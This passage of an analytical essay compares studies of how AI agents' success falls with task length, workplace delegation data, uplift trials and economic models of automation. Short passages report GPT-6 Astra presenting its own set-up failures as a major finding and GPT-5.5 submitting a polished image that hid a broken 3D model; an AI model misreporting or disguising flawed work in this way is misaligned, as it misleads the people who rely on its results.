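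Mertens and colleagues project that, if progress continues at the same pace, the best models will succeed on most of these tasks 88 to 97% of the time by 2030. For average-worker quality, the range is 85 to 96%. They regard these projections as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. Even with a success rate of 88 to 97%, a model would fail 3 to 12% of the time, which is too often for some work.

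### Comparing the slopes

On both studies' curves, making a task ten times longer lowers the log-odds of success (the natural logarithm of the odds) by a fixed amount. That amount is 0.27 in the MIT study and about 2 in METR's, where the slope averages roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length.

Mertens and colleagues also estimated the slope from METR's data themselves and got only 1.08. They may have fitted one curve to all the models together, which would flatten it, because weak models fail at lengths where strong ones still succeed. The table shows what each slope implies for an agent that succeeds 60% of the time on some task:

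| | MIT study | METR's data, MIT estimate | METR's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in log-odds for a task 10 times longer | 0.27 | 1.08 | about 2 |
| Success on a task 10 times longer | 53% | 34% | 17% |
| Success on a task 100 times longer | 47% | 15% | 3% |

METR's curve is therefore four to seven times as steep as the MIT one. The MIT slope also varies between job families:

| Job family | Success rate | Average task length | Fall in log-odds for a task 10 times longer |
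|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 66% | 2.9 hours | 0.39 |
| Computer and mathematical | 56% | 20.2 hours | 0.29 |
| Management | 56% | 16.8 hours | 0.28 |
| Office and administrative support | 64% | 3.2 hours | 0.14 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 65% | 3.8 hours | no clear fall |
| Legal | 50% | 10.1 hours | no clear fall |

In half of the 22 job families, Mertens and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between task length and success. Some of these families have few ratings, so a modest relationship could have gone undetected.

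### A 50% horizon of 100 hours

When the curve is this flat, a single time horizon says very little. The pooled MIT curve is:

log-odds of success = 1.017 − 0.269 × log₁₀(minutes)

For the median task of 165 minutes, the curve gives a success rate of 60%, the same as the overall average. The rate falls to 50% only at about 100 hours. Lowering the required success rate from 60% to 50% therefore lengthens the horizon from about three hours to about 100, a more than 30-fold increase. With METR's average slope, the same change would make the horizon only 1.6 times longer. There is little data near 100 hours, since 90% of the ratings are for tasks of 25 hours or less.

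Two versions of the MIT study show how unstable an estimated horizon can be. The March 2026 version estimated that the best models of the second quarter of 2024 had a 50% horizon of three to four hours. The later version, with data collected up to July 2026, implies 20 to 30 hours for that quarter. The estimated success rate on a task of three and a half hours changed much less between the versions, from about 50% to 56%.

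When METR compared different subjects, it treated the time horizon as meaningless for a benchmark if most models had a slope below 0.25 per doubling. The MIT slope is about 0.08. Nguyen and Fithian warned that, in the nearly flat stretch of METR's data, a much longer horizon need not mean a large gain in ability. Their warning therefore applies to the whole MIT curve.

The MIT study's doubling time needs the same caution. Mertens and colleagues find that the task length at which the best models reach a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, faster than METR's 131 days since 2023. But when success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer, as they do in the MIT study, a small rise in success lengthens the horizon a lot. The odds of success on the MIT tasks grew about 1.5 times a year. With METR's average slope, a doubling time of 131 days implies that the odds on its tasks grew about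 fivefold a year. Models therefore improved much faster on METR's tasks, despite the longer doubling time. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by success rates for this reason.

A flat curve also makes horizons at high success rates very short. The 80% horizon in the MIT study never rose much above five minutes, whereas METR first estimated GPT-5's at 25 minutes.

### Why the MIT curve is so much flatter

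Removing the very short tasks from METR's collection makes its curve only a little less steep. Mertens and colleagues found that the slope in METR's data fell from 1.08 to 0.99 without the shortest tasks. A reader's comment on *How to game the METR plot* describes a similar check, in which average success fell by 7 to 8 percentage points per doubling of task length with or without the short tasks, although length predicted success less accurately without them.

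The difference in subject doesn't explain much either. The slope for computer and mathematical occupations, the closest match to METR's tasks, is 0.29, almost the same as for the whole MIT sample. What each study required the models to do probably matters more than the subject.

On METR's tasks, an early mistake can ruin a long run. In the MIT study, a model read about 150 words and wrote at most 700, whether the task would take a person five minutes or a week, so tasks that were longer for a person were not necessarily longer for the model. The week-long example is to describe a training programme, but a person who estimates a week may be including meetings, research and several drafts.

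Mertens and colleagues offer a similar explanation, in which the slope depends on how fast the number of critical steps, which must all go right, grows with task length. Suppose that a METR task ten times as long has ten times as many critical steps. If nothing else differed, a slope a quarter as steep would mean that an MIT task ten times as long had only about 1.8 times as many.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that length itself can cause errors when a model carries out a chain of steps. Zhao gave a small Qwen model chains of simple arithmetic in which each result fed into the next. The model got every step of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs, but when the same 24 steps began a 48-step chain, it got them all right in only 573. A follow-up experiment suggested that the longer lists of numbers in the prompt were the main cause. The MIT prompts, by contrast,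 were all of similar length.

The way Mertens and colleagues chose their tasks may also have flattened the curve. GPT-5 rejected examples that a language model couldn't complete in text or that needed outside information. This probably removed a larger share of long tasks than short ones, because long tasks often involve files, software and other people. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out some of this work. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (2026), the group's announcement of the study, notes that AI still fails at more than 95% of remote freelance projects.

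The curve may also be shallow because raters were more lenient towards long tasks, where mistakes are harder to see. In one answer about the restaurant bills, the model charged two groups $6 each for half a plate of calamari, when each owed $3. Anyone can check that in a minute, but judging whether a training programme would work could take months. Simply raising the standard does not make the curve steeper, though. In the March version, the slope was 0.31 for answers scoring at least 7 and 0.23 for those scoring 9.

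Raters may also have accepted a plan in place of the finished work. In one example, the task is to produce a computer training session that includes a quick-reference guide and a short quiz. The answer that Mertens and colleagues reprint as a good one says that staff will receive links to both but contains neither, so somebody would still have to write them before a company could run the session. Mertens and colleagues did not test whether raters were more likely to accept a plan when the task was longer.

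Nobody timed people doing the MIT tasks, so the durations are guesses. Random errors in them would flatten the curve by mixing short and long tasks. Mertens and colleagues simulated this and found that the durations would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to flatten a slope of 1.08 to 0.27. METR's analysis of its own estimated times implies a typical error of about a factor of two. The MIT raters may have been less accurate than METR's experts, but errors in the durations are unlikely to account for most of the gap between the two slopes.

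Pooling many models and kinds of work in one curve could hide steeper individual curves, but fitting each model separately did not produce consistently steeper ones. Comparing tasks only within the same occupation made the slope even gentler, at 0.17. The pooled curve therefore falls partly because occupations with longer tasks tend to have lower success rates. Tasks within an occupation can still vary a lot in difficulty for reasons other than length, and the study can't rule out that this flattens the curve.

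Real use also provides some evidence of a gentle slope. Anthropic (2026) studied two million records of people and businesses using Claude in November 2025. Claude itself judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long it would take a person. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that, among requests sent through Anthropic's programming interface, mostly by businesses, success fell from roughly 60% on tasks under an hour to about 45% on tasks over five hours. If typical tasks in the two groups took half an hour and ten hours, the slope would be about 0.5 for a tenfold increase in length.

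Claude's 50% horizon was about 3.5 hours for these requests and 19 hours in the chat app. The model that handled most of this use had a horizon of about two hours on METR's tasks. Anthropic notes that users tend to bring tasks they expect Claude to manage, and that they can split up long tasks and correct mistakes. Both would flatten the curve. A gentle slope therefore isn't peculiar to the MIT survey, but agents working alone might not have one.

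The MIT slope therefore most likely arose because the models wrote short, self-contained answers instead of carrying out long chains of actions. The selection of tasks and lenient rating of long ones may also have contributed.

### How sudden the change would be

Even METR's steep curve implies a change that takes years. At METR's average slope, an agent's success rate on tasks of a given length rises from 10% to 90% when its horizon doubles about 7.3 times, which takes around 2.6 years at 131 days per doubling. At the pace of the MIT study, the same rise would take almost 11 years. Within a year, a success rate of 30% would rise to about 70% on METR's figures and to 39% on the MIT study's.

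METR's results support the claim that agents can go from usually failing to usually succeeding at well-specified software tasks of a given length within a few years. They do not show that the same will happen in office work. The MIT study supports the claim that, on text tasks that fit in a short prompt, the quality of AI answers has improved broadly and task length is a weak predictor of which answers people will accept. The study doesn't "overturn" METR's finding, despite the title of its announcement, because Mertens and colleagues did not test agents on long projects. The newest models they tested date from August 2025, so the study also can't show whether progress has sped up since.

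Gradual improvement on average can also hide sudden changes in particular tasks. Suppose an AI system's success rate on 1,000 tasks of the same length rises from 60% to 70%. Its chance of success may have risen from 60% to 70% on every task. Or it may have always succeeded on 600 tasks and always failed on the other 400, and now always succeeds on 100 of those 400. In the second case, the people who do those 100 tasks would experience a sudden change.

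Repeated runs can help tell such cases apart, as Zhao shows. In the example, if every task had a 60% chance of success, the chance of succeeding twice in a row on a randomly chosen task would at first be 36%. If the system always succeeded on 600 tasks and never on the rest, it would be 60%. METR's repeated runs usually give the same result, which suggests that the second case is closer to the truth for software. The MIT study collected only one answer from a given model to each example, so its data don't show which case is closer to the truth for office work.

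## What agents complete in real workplaces

At work, people who assign tasks need the results, and they can choose what to give an agent, help it along the way and reject its output. Success rates ranged from zero to about 70% across four attempts to measure agents on this kind of work. Much of the spread comes from differences in who set the tasks, who judged the results and whether a person could step in.

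### Work that OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI estimates how often coding agents complete tasks from its researchers without human intervention. It published its latest figures in November in *Research acceleration* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents in October completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

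These figures imply a far shorter time horizon than METR's. If typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric mean of each range's endpoints), a logistic curve through the October figures reaches 50% at a little over two hours, and one through the March figures reaches it at about 50 minutes. On METR's tasks, the best model's horizon was about a working week. The October curve is nearly as steep as METR's, with log-odds falling by 0.46 for each doubling of task length, compared with METR's average of 0.6. Each curve rests on only two points, but longer tasks do seem clearly harder for agents to finish alone at OpenAI, unlike in the MIT study.

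OpenAI had released its first figures in September under the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out sessions with uncertain outcomes. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention. Researchers therefore completed at least twice as many of these tasks with agents as the agents completed alone.

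The November comparison used an updated method, and OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate. That change could inflate the measured improvement if researchers learned what agents are good at and so got more successes from the same model, or understate it if they gave better models harder work.

Agents' success rates depend heavily on the kind of task. From August to mid-October, agents completed an estimated 79% of requests to monitor training runs for problems, but only 25% of requests to write code for running and serving finished models. If a team's requests were split evenly between the two, its overall success rate would be 52%. If monitoring grew to 70% of requests, the rate would rise to 63%, even if the model stayed the same.

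OpenAI also reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which cites this figure, points out that running time is a poor measure of the quality of the work. Better evidence that the agents are useful is that attendance fell during 2026 at the office hours OpenAI teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

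The researchers still complained about "AI slop" and agents' judgement. They said people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that were discussed in the interviews, but that Codex had helped produce important insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a broad request while a person supervises. The share is weighted by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. It covers all the work, so it cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's success rate on delegated tasks. Neither figure measures how fast the models themselves improve. METR estimated that the pace of improvement had roughly doubled at Anthropic, but only for abilities on well-specified tasks.

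### How far users let agents go

Anthropic reported in early 2026 that the longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns, the stretches it works before stopping, had grown from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months. The typical turn lasted less than a minute. Experienced users let Claude act without approval more often than new users did, but they also interrupted it more often.

These times are much shorter than the horizon of over five hours that METR had measured for Claude Opus 4.5, but that horizon is based on how long the tasks take people. Most requests are also small, and users may stop an agent to check its work even when it could have continued.

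Success fell only gradually with task length in Anthropic's records of business requests from November 2025. It fell about three times as steeply at OpenAI. One likely reason is that OpenAI counted only tasks that agents completed unaided, and its researchers had to steer agents more as tasks became more complex. Anthropic, by contrast, still counted the result when users corrected Claude partway through.

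In both companies' data, the people using the agents chose the tasks. Suppose an agent could do 30% of a team's tasks, and the team knew exactly which ones. The team would delegate only those, and the records would show 100% success. A high success rate on delegated work may therefore reflect users' knowledge of the agent more than the share of their work it can do.

### A research group tests its own tasks

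Epoch AI avoids this selection by giving models tasks its staff do regularly, whether or not anyone would normally delegate them. Staff judge the results by the standards they apply to each other. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports on six models in November. None met the standard for an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-scoring models on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index.

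*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an October round of tests covering five categories of task, including graphic design and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye scored each result against a list of requirements. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but a human employee who submitted any of the results would have had to revise or redo it.

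When asked to run a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output token limit too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models. Someone who did not check the set-up could have drawn the wrong conclusion from the whole experiment. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style but still put too much information in its chart.

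Hong and colleagues point out that the requirements AI meets may be the easy ones, so a score of 65% does not mean that it is 65% of the way to automating the tasks. A small rise in the average score could also turn many failed tasks into finished ones. If a task had 20 independent requirements, a model that met each one 95% of the time would meet all of them only 36% of the time, while a model that met each one 99% of the time would meet all of them 82% of the time.

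Selection also affects the result that no model met the standard. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. A test that drops tasks once AI can do them will always make AI look unready. The test still shows where current models fail, but its headline result does not measure the share of Epoch AI's work that AI can do.

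Epoch AI is also a single small organisation that mostly does research, writing and data analysis. An earlier test by one of its researchers, Anson Ho, covered only one job. AI failed every task in that test too, though Ho expected this to change by the end of the decade.

### Whole freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index*, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, covers a much wider range of work. Freelancers had completed its 240 projects for pay, and The Decoder puts their combined value at $144,000. The projects span 23 fields and more than 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI. The average project therefore took a person at least 25 hours and was worth about $600.

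An agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished work without human help. One client wanted a 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company and supplied only a recorded voiceover. Human evaluators compare each result with the work a paid professional delivered. A project counts as automated only if they judge the agent's version at least as good.

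When the benchmark launched in 2025, the best agent automated 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026. Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Out of 240 projects, the best result rose from 6 successes to 38, an increase far too large to be chance. The gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 is only five projects and could easily be chance.

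Better scaffolding may account for some of the rise. The newer models ran in Claude Code or Codex and could also operate graphical programs such as Blender and GIMP. A second agent reviewed each result as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised its work until the reviewer approved it or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that this review improved the results. Scaffolding can't fully explain Fable 5's lead, because Opus 4.8 had the same kind of set-up and automated half as many projects. Fable 5 did have a larger budget, $150 per project instead of $50, to allow for its higher price per token.

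Agents could still produce work that looked finished but wasn't. One client asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. An evaluator had to open the 3D file to find this out.

The Center for AI Safety also tried using an AI judge, which it calibrated to match human judgements of older models. On newer models, the AI judge was far too generous:

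| Model | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Older models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models almost correctly but would have greatly exaggerated their progress. OpenAI's research figures also rely on AI to judge success. The judging was easier in some respects, because it covered only tasks with a known outcome and didn't involve inspecting 3D models. But an automated judge can become less accurate as the work it judges becomes more convincing, and a rising success rate may partly reflect that loss of accuracy.

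In the Remote Labor Index, agents' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly with the time professionals had needed for a project, so the Center for AI Safety does not calculate time horizons from the index. Agents could sometimes finish hours of coding or digital art in minutes, but they could not do some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music from a recording or trying out a video game. Mertens and colleagues also found that task length only weakly predicted success in their ratings of office tasks. Their models wrote short answers, but the Remote Labor Index projects required long runs and finished files, so short answers cannot be the only reason that success does not fall with task length. Differences between kinds of work can also hide the effect of length within each kind.

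### Why two tests of professional work disagree

GDPval, a test that OpenAI introduced in September 2025, gives a much more favourable picture. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote the tasks, based on their own work. The model works without help, typically to produce a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Other professionals in the same occupation then compare its result with a human expert's without knowing which is which.

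At launch, graders rated the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the expert in 47.6% of comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2, but the same model automated only 2.5% of projects in the Remote Labor Index.

| Source of the figures | Who set the tasks | Who judged the results | Could a person step in? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's researchers | The researchers themselves | An AI classifier, in the September figures | Yes, but the headline rate excludes those tasks | 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, October 2026 |
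| Epoch AI | Its staff | Its staff | No | No model met the employee standard, November 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelancers' clients | Human evaluators | No | 15.8%, mid-2026 |
| GDPval | Professionals | Professionals in the same occupation | No | 70.9%, December 2025 |

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare AI with paid professionals, so different standards of comparison are unlikely to explain a gap this large. The type of work probably matters more. Language models are well suited to producing documents and spreadsheets, but many freelance projects involve 3D models, video or sound, which require an agent to operate specialised software and notice whether the result looks or sounds right.

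Projects in the Remote Labor Index also tend to be larger, with several parts that must all be acceptable, so a single missing file can make a project fail even if most of the work is good. If an agent had a 70% chance of getting each part right and a project had five independent parts, it would complete only 17% of projects. A reader of the post by Hong and colleagues cites a breakdown in which 45.6% of the index's early failures were below professional standard and another 35.7% were incomplete or malformed.

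The choice of occupations affects the scores too. OpenAI chose the occupations in GDPval from the sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call this a mistake because AI's effects are very uneven and many tasks are not worth the price of the best models. Their own test has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance, and they deliberately left out government and real estate. Their selection is sensible for following the most valuable uses of AI, but GDPval's is better for estimating how much of all human work AI could do, because that requires the omitted fields as well.

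A high score on either test would still leave much of a job untested. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both to go along with real usefulness, but note that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. Someone has already found out what the client wants, gathered the files and written the brief, which is a large part of the work in many jobs.

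### Whether AI makes people faster

The number of tasks an agent finishes alone doesn't show whether it saves time. METR has tried to measure the time saved directly.

In METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer (METR, 2026). METR had measured horizons of one to two hours for leading models of that period. In a talk published by AI Engineer, Joel Becker of METR explains that the two results measure different things. The horizon compares an agent with people new to a project, while the developers in the trial knew their projects well and needed results good enough to keep.

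A simple model shows how an agent can complete many tasks and still slow people down. Suppose a person asks an agent to do a task, checks the result, and does the whole task from scratch if the agent has failed. If instructing and checking take a fraction c of the time the person would need alone, and the agent succeeds with probability p, the expected time is:

c + (1 − p)

If the agent's success rate is 46% and c is 10%, the person needs 64% of the original time and works about 1.6 times as fast. If c is 46%, the agent saves no time. If c is 60%, the work takes 14% longer than without the agent.

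The model leaves out failures that are partly useful. In Epoch AI's test, no result was good enough to use unchanged, so p would be zero. But if checking and repairing a result took half as long as doing the task from scratch, the employee would still work twice as fast.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on how long tasks took in either group.

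METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because the people who benefited most from AI had become less willing to take part in the trial. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse.

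Timing tasks had also become harder because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, so the hours they recorded for one task no longer had a clear meaning. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially. The interviews and the direction of the bias support this conclusion, but METR calls the data very weak evidence for the size of the speedup.

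Workers' own estimates are higher. In a METR survey published in May 2026, 349 technical workers reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2 at the median. METR sees reasons to doubt gains that large, and it found in earlier research that developers' estimates of their own speed-up can be unreliable.

The comparison is also harder when people change what they work on. Suppose an agent lets an analyst build a set of charts in two hours that would have taken ten by hand. The charts took a fifth of the time, but if the analyst would never have spent ten hours on them, the gain in value is less than fivefold. METR therefore distinguishes the speed-up on the tasks people did before, the speed-up on the tasks they do now, and the change in the value of their work.

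METR's latest approach is to give everyone the same task and vary the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them to Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the result that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

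Because METR chose the task, participants could not hold back work that suited AI. But the 1.8 figure compares two models, so it does not measure how much faster people work with Fable 5 than without AI. The pilot also covered only one task, which was well suited to agents. A program can measure a script's speed within minutes, so both the agent and the person can quickly tell whether a change helped.

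## From longer tasks to a share of human work

A time horizon describes single tasks, whereas forecasts of automation are usually about jobs or about all working time. Getting from one to the other takes five premises:

1. Time horizons keep growing.
2. The growth reaches the kinds of task that make up people's jobs.
3. Firms can split jobs into tasks, so that agents take over some and people do the rest.
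4. Agents do those tasks more cheaply than people, counting failed attempts and human checking.
5. Firms adopt the agents.

If all five hold, agents will take over a growing share of human working time. Horizons on well-specified software tasks have doubled every few months since 2023, but the evidence that other work follows the same trend is much weaker. Even if it does, longer horizons don't show that agents replace anyone. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, extends METR's trend to tasks that take people a workday, a week, a month and a year. It describes the resulting dates as an extrapolation, "not a forecast of product replacement". How much work is automated also depends on how jobs divide, what agents cost and whether firms use them.

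### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists often model an occupation as a bundle of tasks. A new technology changes the time or cost of particular tasks, and the effect on the occupation is the sum of those changes. Economists use this approach partly because jobs can change a lot while their titles stay the same. Between 1960 and 1998, American work moved away from routine tasks, and most of that shift took place within occupations.

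Adding up the tasks requires weights, and counting each task once can be very misleading. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, estimated how much of their working time people spend on each task in O\*NET. They then compared the share of tasks "exposed" to AI, meaning those on which a language model could save much of the time, with the share of working time those tasks take up:

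| Occupation | Share of tasks exposed | Share of working time exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Massage therapists | 44% | 16% |
| Forest and conservation workers | 29% | 4% |
| Actuaries | 37% | 89% |

Weighting tasks by the time workers spend on them lowers measured exposure to language models in most occupations and raises it in the most exposed ones. A language model could help massage therapists with treatment plans and records, for example, but they spend most of the day on massage. Actuaries have many unexposed tasks, such as testifying before public agencies, but spend most of their time on analysis and calculation. The weighting also replaces 11 of the 25 occupations ranked as most exposed. Most of those that drop out are clerical or customer service jobs, and the newcomers include statisticians, economists and computer programmers.

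The time shares are estimates. O\*NET surveys show how often workers do each task but not how long it takes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore had a language model judge which of two tasks takes longer, then calculated durations that fitted the resulting ranking, the frequencies and a seven-hour day. In five occupations, they also asked 10 or 11 workers to rank the tasks. The model's ranking agreed with the workers' about as closely as individual workers agreed with their group. This supports the order of the tasks more than the exact hours, so the 89% for actuaries is a rough figure.

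Exposure also includes tasks where AI only helps a worker who stays in charge, so the share of work time that agents could take over completely must be smaller. For analytical jobs, that share depends heavily on the agents' time horizon, because the exposed tasks tend to be long.

### The limit set by the remaining work

Suppose a consultant needs ten hours to produce a report, and agents take over eight of them. The consultant can now produce five reports in ten hours. In general, if agents take over a share s of working time and people still have to do the rest, output per worker rises by a factor of at most:

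1 / (1 − s)

Output doubles when agents do 50% of the work, and rises fivefold at 80% and twentyfold at 95%. Going from 80% to 95% therefore multiplies output by four, almost as much as the fivefold increase from the first 80%. Agents that can do most of a job may bring modest gains for years, then large ones as they take over the last human tasks.

Economists call this weak-link production, in which the scarcest or worst input limits the whole. A well-known version is the O-ring model, named after the defective gasket whose failure led to the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 (*The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity*, 2025). One bad step can destroy the value of all the others, so a job that is 95% automated may still depend on a person who catches the error in the other 5%.

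Checking the agents' work lowers the limit further. If checking each automated task takes a tenth of the time people used to spend doing it, the consultant's fivefold gain falls to about 3.6-fold. With 95% of the work automated, the gain is about sevenfold instead of twentyfold. It cannot exceed tenfold, even if agents take over all the work.

The formula assumes that every report needs the same mixture of tasks as before. In practice, a firm might use much more of whatever has become cheap, for example by running a hundred analyses and holding fewer meetings. Economists describe how easily one task can make up for another by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero when the mixture is fixed. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives a more general limit for AI research:

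1 / (1 − s)^(1/(1 − σ))

Tadepalli uses a value of 0.61 for σ, taken from GATE, Epoch AI's model of the economic effects of automation. With that value and unlimited computation to run the agents, automating half of the work could raise output almost sixfold, and automating 80% could raise it about 62-fold. Nobody knows the right value, and Tadepalli gives a range from 0 to 0.83. *GATE* (2025) acknowledges that a single constant is a crude summary of relationships that probably vary between tasks and over time.

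Firms can also redesign the job, and may get little from AI until they do. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models production as a sequence of required steps, in which a firm can hand AI a run of neighbouring steps, called a chain. Suppose AI can do three of the six steps in a process. If the three are next to each other, a person can hand over the work and check it just once. If they alternate with human steps, the person has to do this three times.

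A firm can therefore benefit from giving AI a step that a person does better, if that joins two chains together. The task-by-task method would assign this step to the person and underestimate how much the firm would automate. The method can also overestimate automation, because scattered steps that AI could do may not be worth handing over. Demirer and colleagues find that AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring ones, as their model predicts.

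A firm that redesigns its work can drop meetings that existed only to pass information between employees, but not a signature that the law requires from a doctor. *GATE* notes that regulation could also keep people in some occupations, such as judges and lawyers, even if AI could do their tasks.

### When delegation pays

An agent that can do a task may still be too expensive once someone has paid for its failures. As in the estimate of time saved, suppose that the person does the whole task if the agent fails. If the person would cost W, an attempt costs a, checking costs v and the agent succeeds with probability p, the expected cost is:

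a + v + (1 − p)W

Delegation pays when this is less than W, which means that p must be greater than (a + v)/W.

Take a two-hour task for an engineer who costs $120 an hour, so that W is $240. An attempt costs $10 and checking takes 20 minutes, or $40. Delegation then pays if the agent succeeds more than 21% of the time. At a success rate of 50%, the expected cost is $170, a saving of 29%. The break-even point moves when the costs change:

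| Costs | Success rate needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $10 per attempt, 20 minutes of checking | 21% |
| Free agent, 20 minutes of checking | 17% |
| $60 per attempt, 20 minutes of checking | 42% |
| $10 per attempt, one hour of checking | 54% |

Cutting the agent's price to zero would help little, because most of the cost comes from checking its work. Even at $10 per attempt, an agent that succeeds half the time loses money if each check takes an hour.

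Retrying can increase the savings. If attempts were independent, retrying until one passed would cost (a + v)/p on average, or $100 at a 50% success rate. The break-even point would stay the same. But agents often fail repeatedly on the same tasks, so the actual savings would be smaller, and the firm would need a rule for when to give up.

Failures that nobody notices can wipe out the saving. Suppose the check misses one failure in ten, and each missed failure does $2,000 of damage. At a 50% success rate, the expected cost rises from $170 to $258, more than the person would have cost. (This supposes that the person would have made no such mistakes.)

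The price of an attempt may also rise as agents take on longer tasks. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* uses a METR graph in which models' time horizons increase with spending, and divides the spending by the time horizon to get a cost per hour of human work. Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour at its cheapest point and $13 near the limit of its abilities, while o3 cost $40 and $350 at the same points. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks. The second figure equals the hourly rate Ord gives for a human engineer.

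At $120 an hour, one attempt at the two-hour task would cost $240, so delegating it could never save money. At $13 an hour, an attempt would cost $26 and the break-even success rate would be about 28%.

Ord saw "moderate evidence" that hourly costs were rising exponentially, which would mean that practical use falls further and further behind METR's trend. The evidence has weaknesses, some of which Ord points out. It covers few models, all from 2025 or earlier, and METR had estimated the prices of o3 and GPT-5 from those of o1, so the true costs could be several times lower. The method may also overstate costs because the horizon reached at a given spending limit depends partly on successes on much longer tasks, which use more of the money. A typical two-hour task could therefore cost far less than the limit that a two-hour horizon requires. Ord is still right that a horizon doesn't measure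 price, but these figures are a poor guide to what agents cost now.

The Remote Labor Index gives a newer comparison. Its projects were worth about $600 on average, and Fable 5 completed 15.8% of them with a budget of up to $150 each. If it used its whole budget every time, each success would cost about $950, so a firm that gave it every project would lose money even before paying anyone to check the results. A firm that knew in advance which projects Fable 5 could complete would assign it only those, and would pay at most $150 for about $600 of work. At these prices, predicting an agent's failures is worth more than a moderate price cut.

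### Working out a share

The break-even success rate can serve as the reliability a task requires. It may be 20% or 50% when checking is quick and failures are harmless, but it may be 99% when failures are hard to spot and do damage. Given the required reliability, a time horizon and the distribution of task lengths, one can calculate the share of working time that agents could take over.

Suppose people in a job spend equal time on tasks in ten bands of length. The first band covers tasks of 7.5 to 15 minutes, and each later band covers tasks twice as long as the one before, up to 64 to 128 hours. Within each band, time is also spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. While the horizon is within this range, each doubling adds 10 percentage points to the share of working time spent on tasks no longer than the horizon.

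The agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and the same success–duration curve as the example agent in earlier sections. A two-hour horizon is close to what OpenAI's October figures imply for the tasks its researchers delegate. The calculation counts every task up to the length at which the agent meets the required reliability:

| Required reliability | Longest task now | Share of working time now | Longest task after two doublings | Share after two doublings |
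|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours | 40% | 8 hours | 60% |
| 80% | 24 minutes | 17% | 96 minutes | 37% |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 3% | 37 minutes | 23% |
| 95% | 4 minutes | 0% | 16 minutes | 11% |
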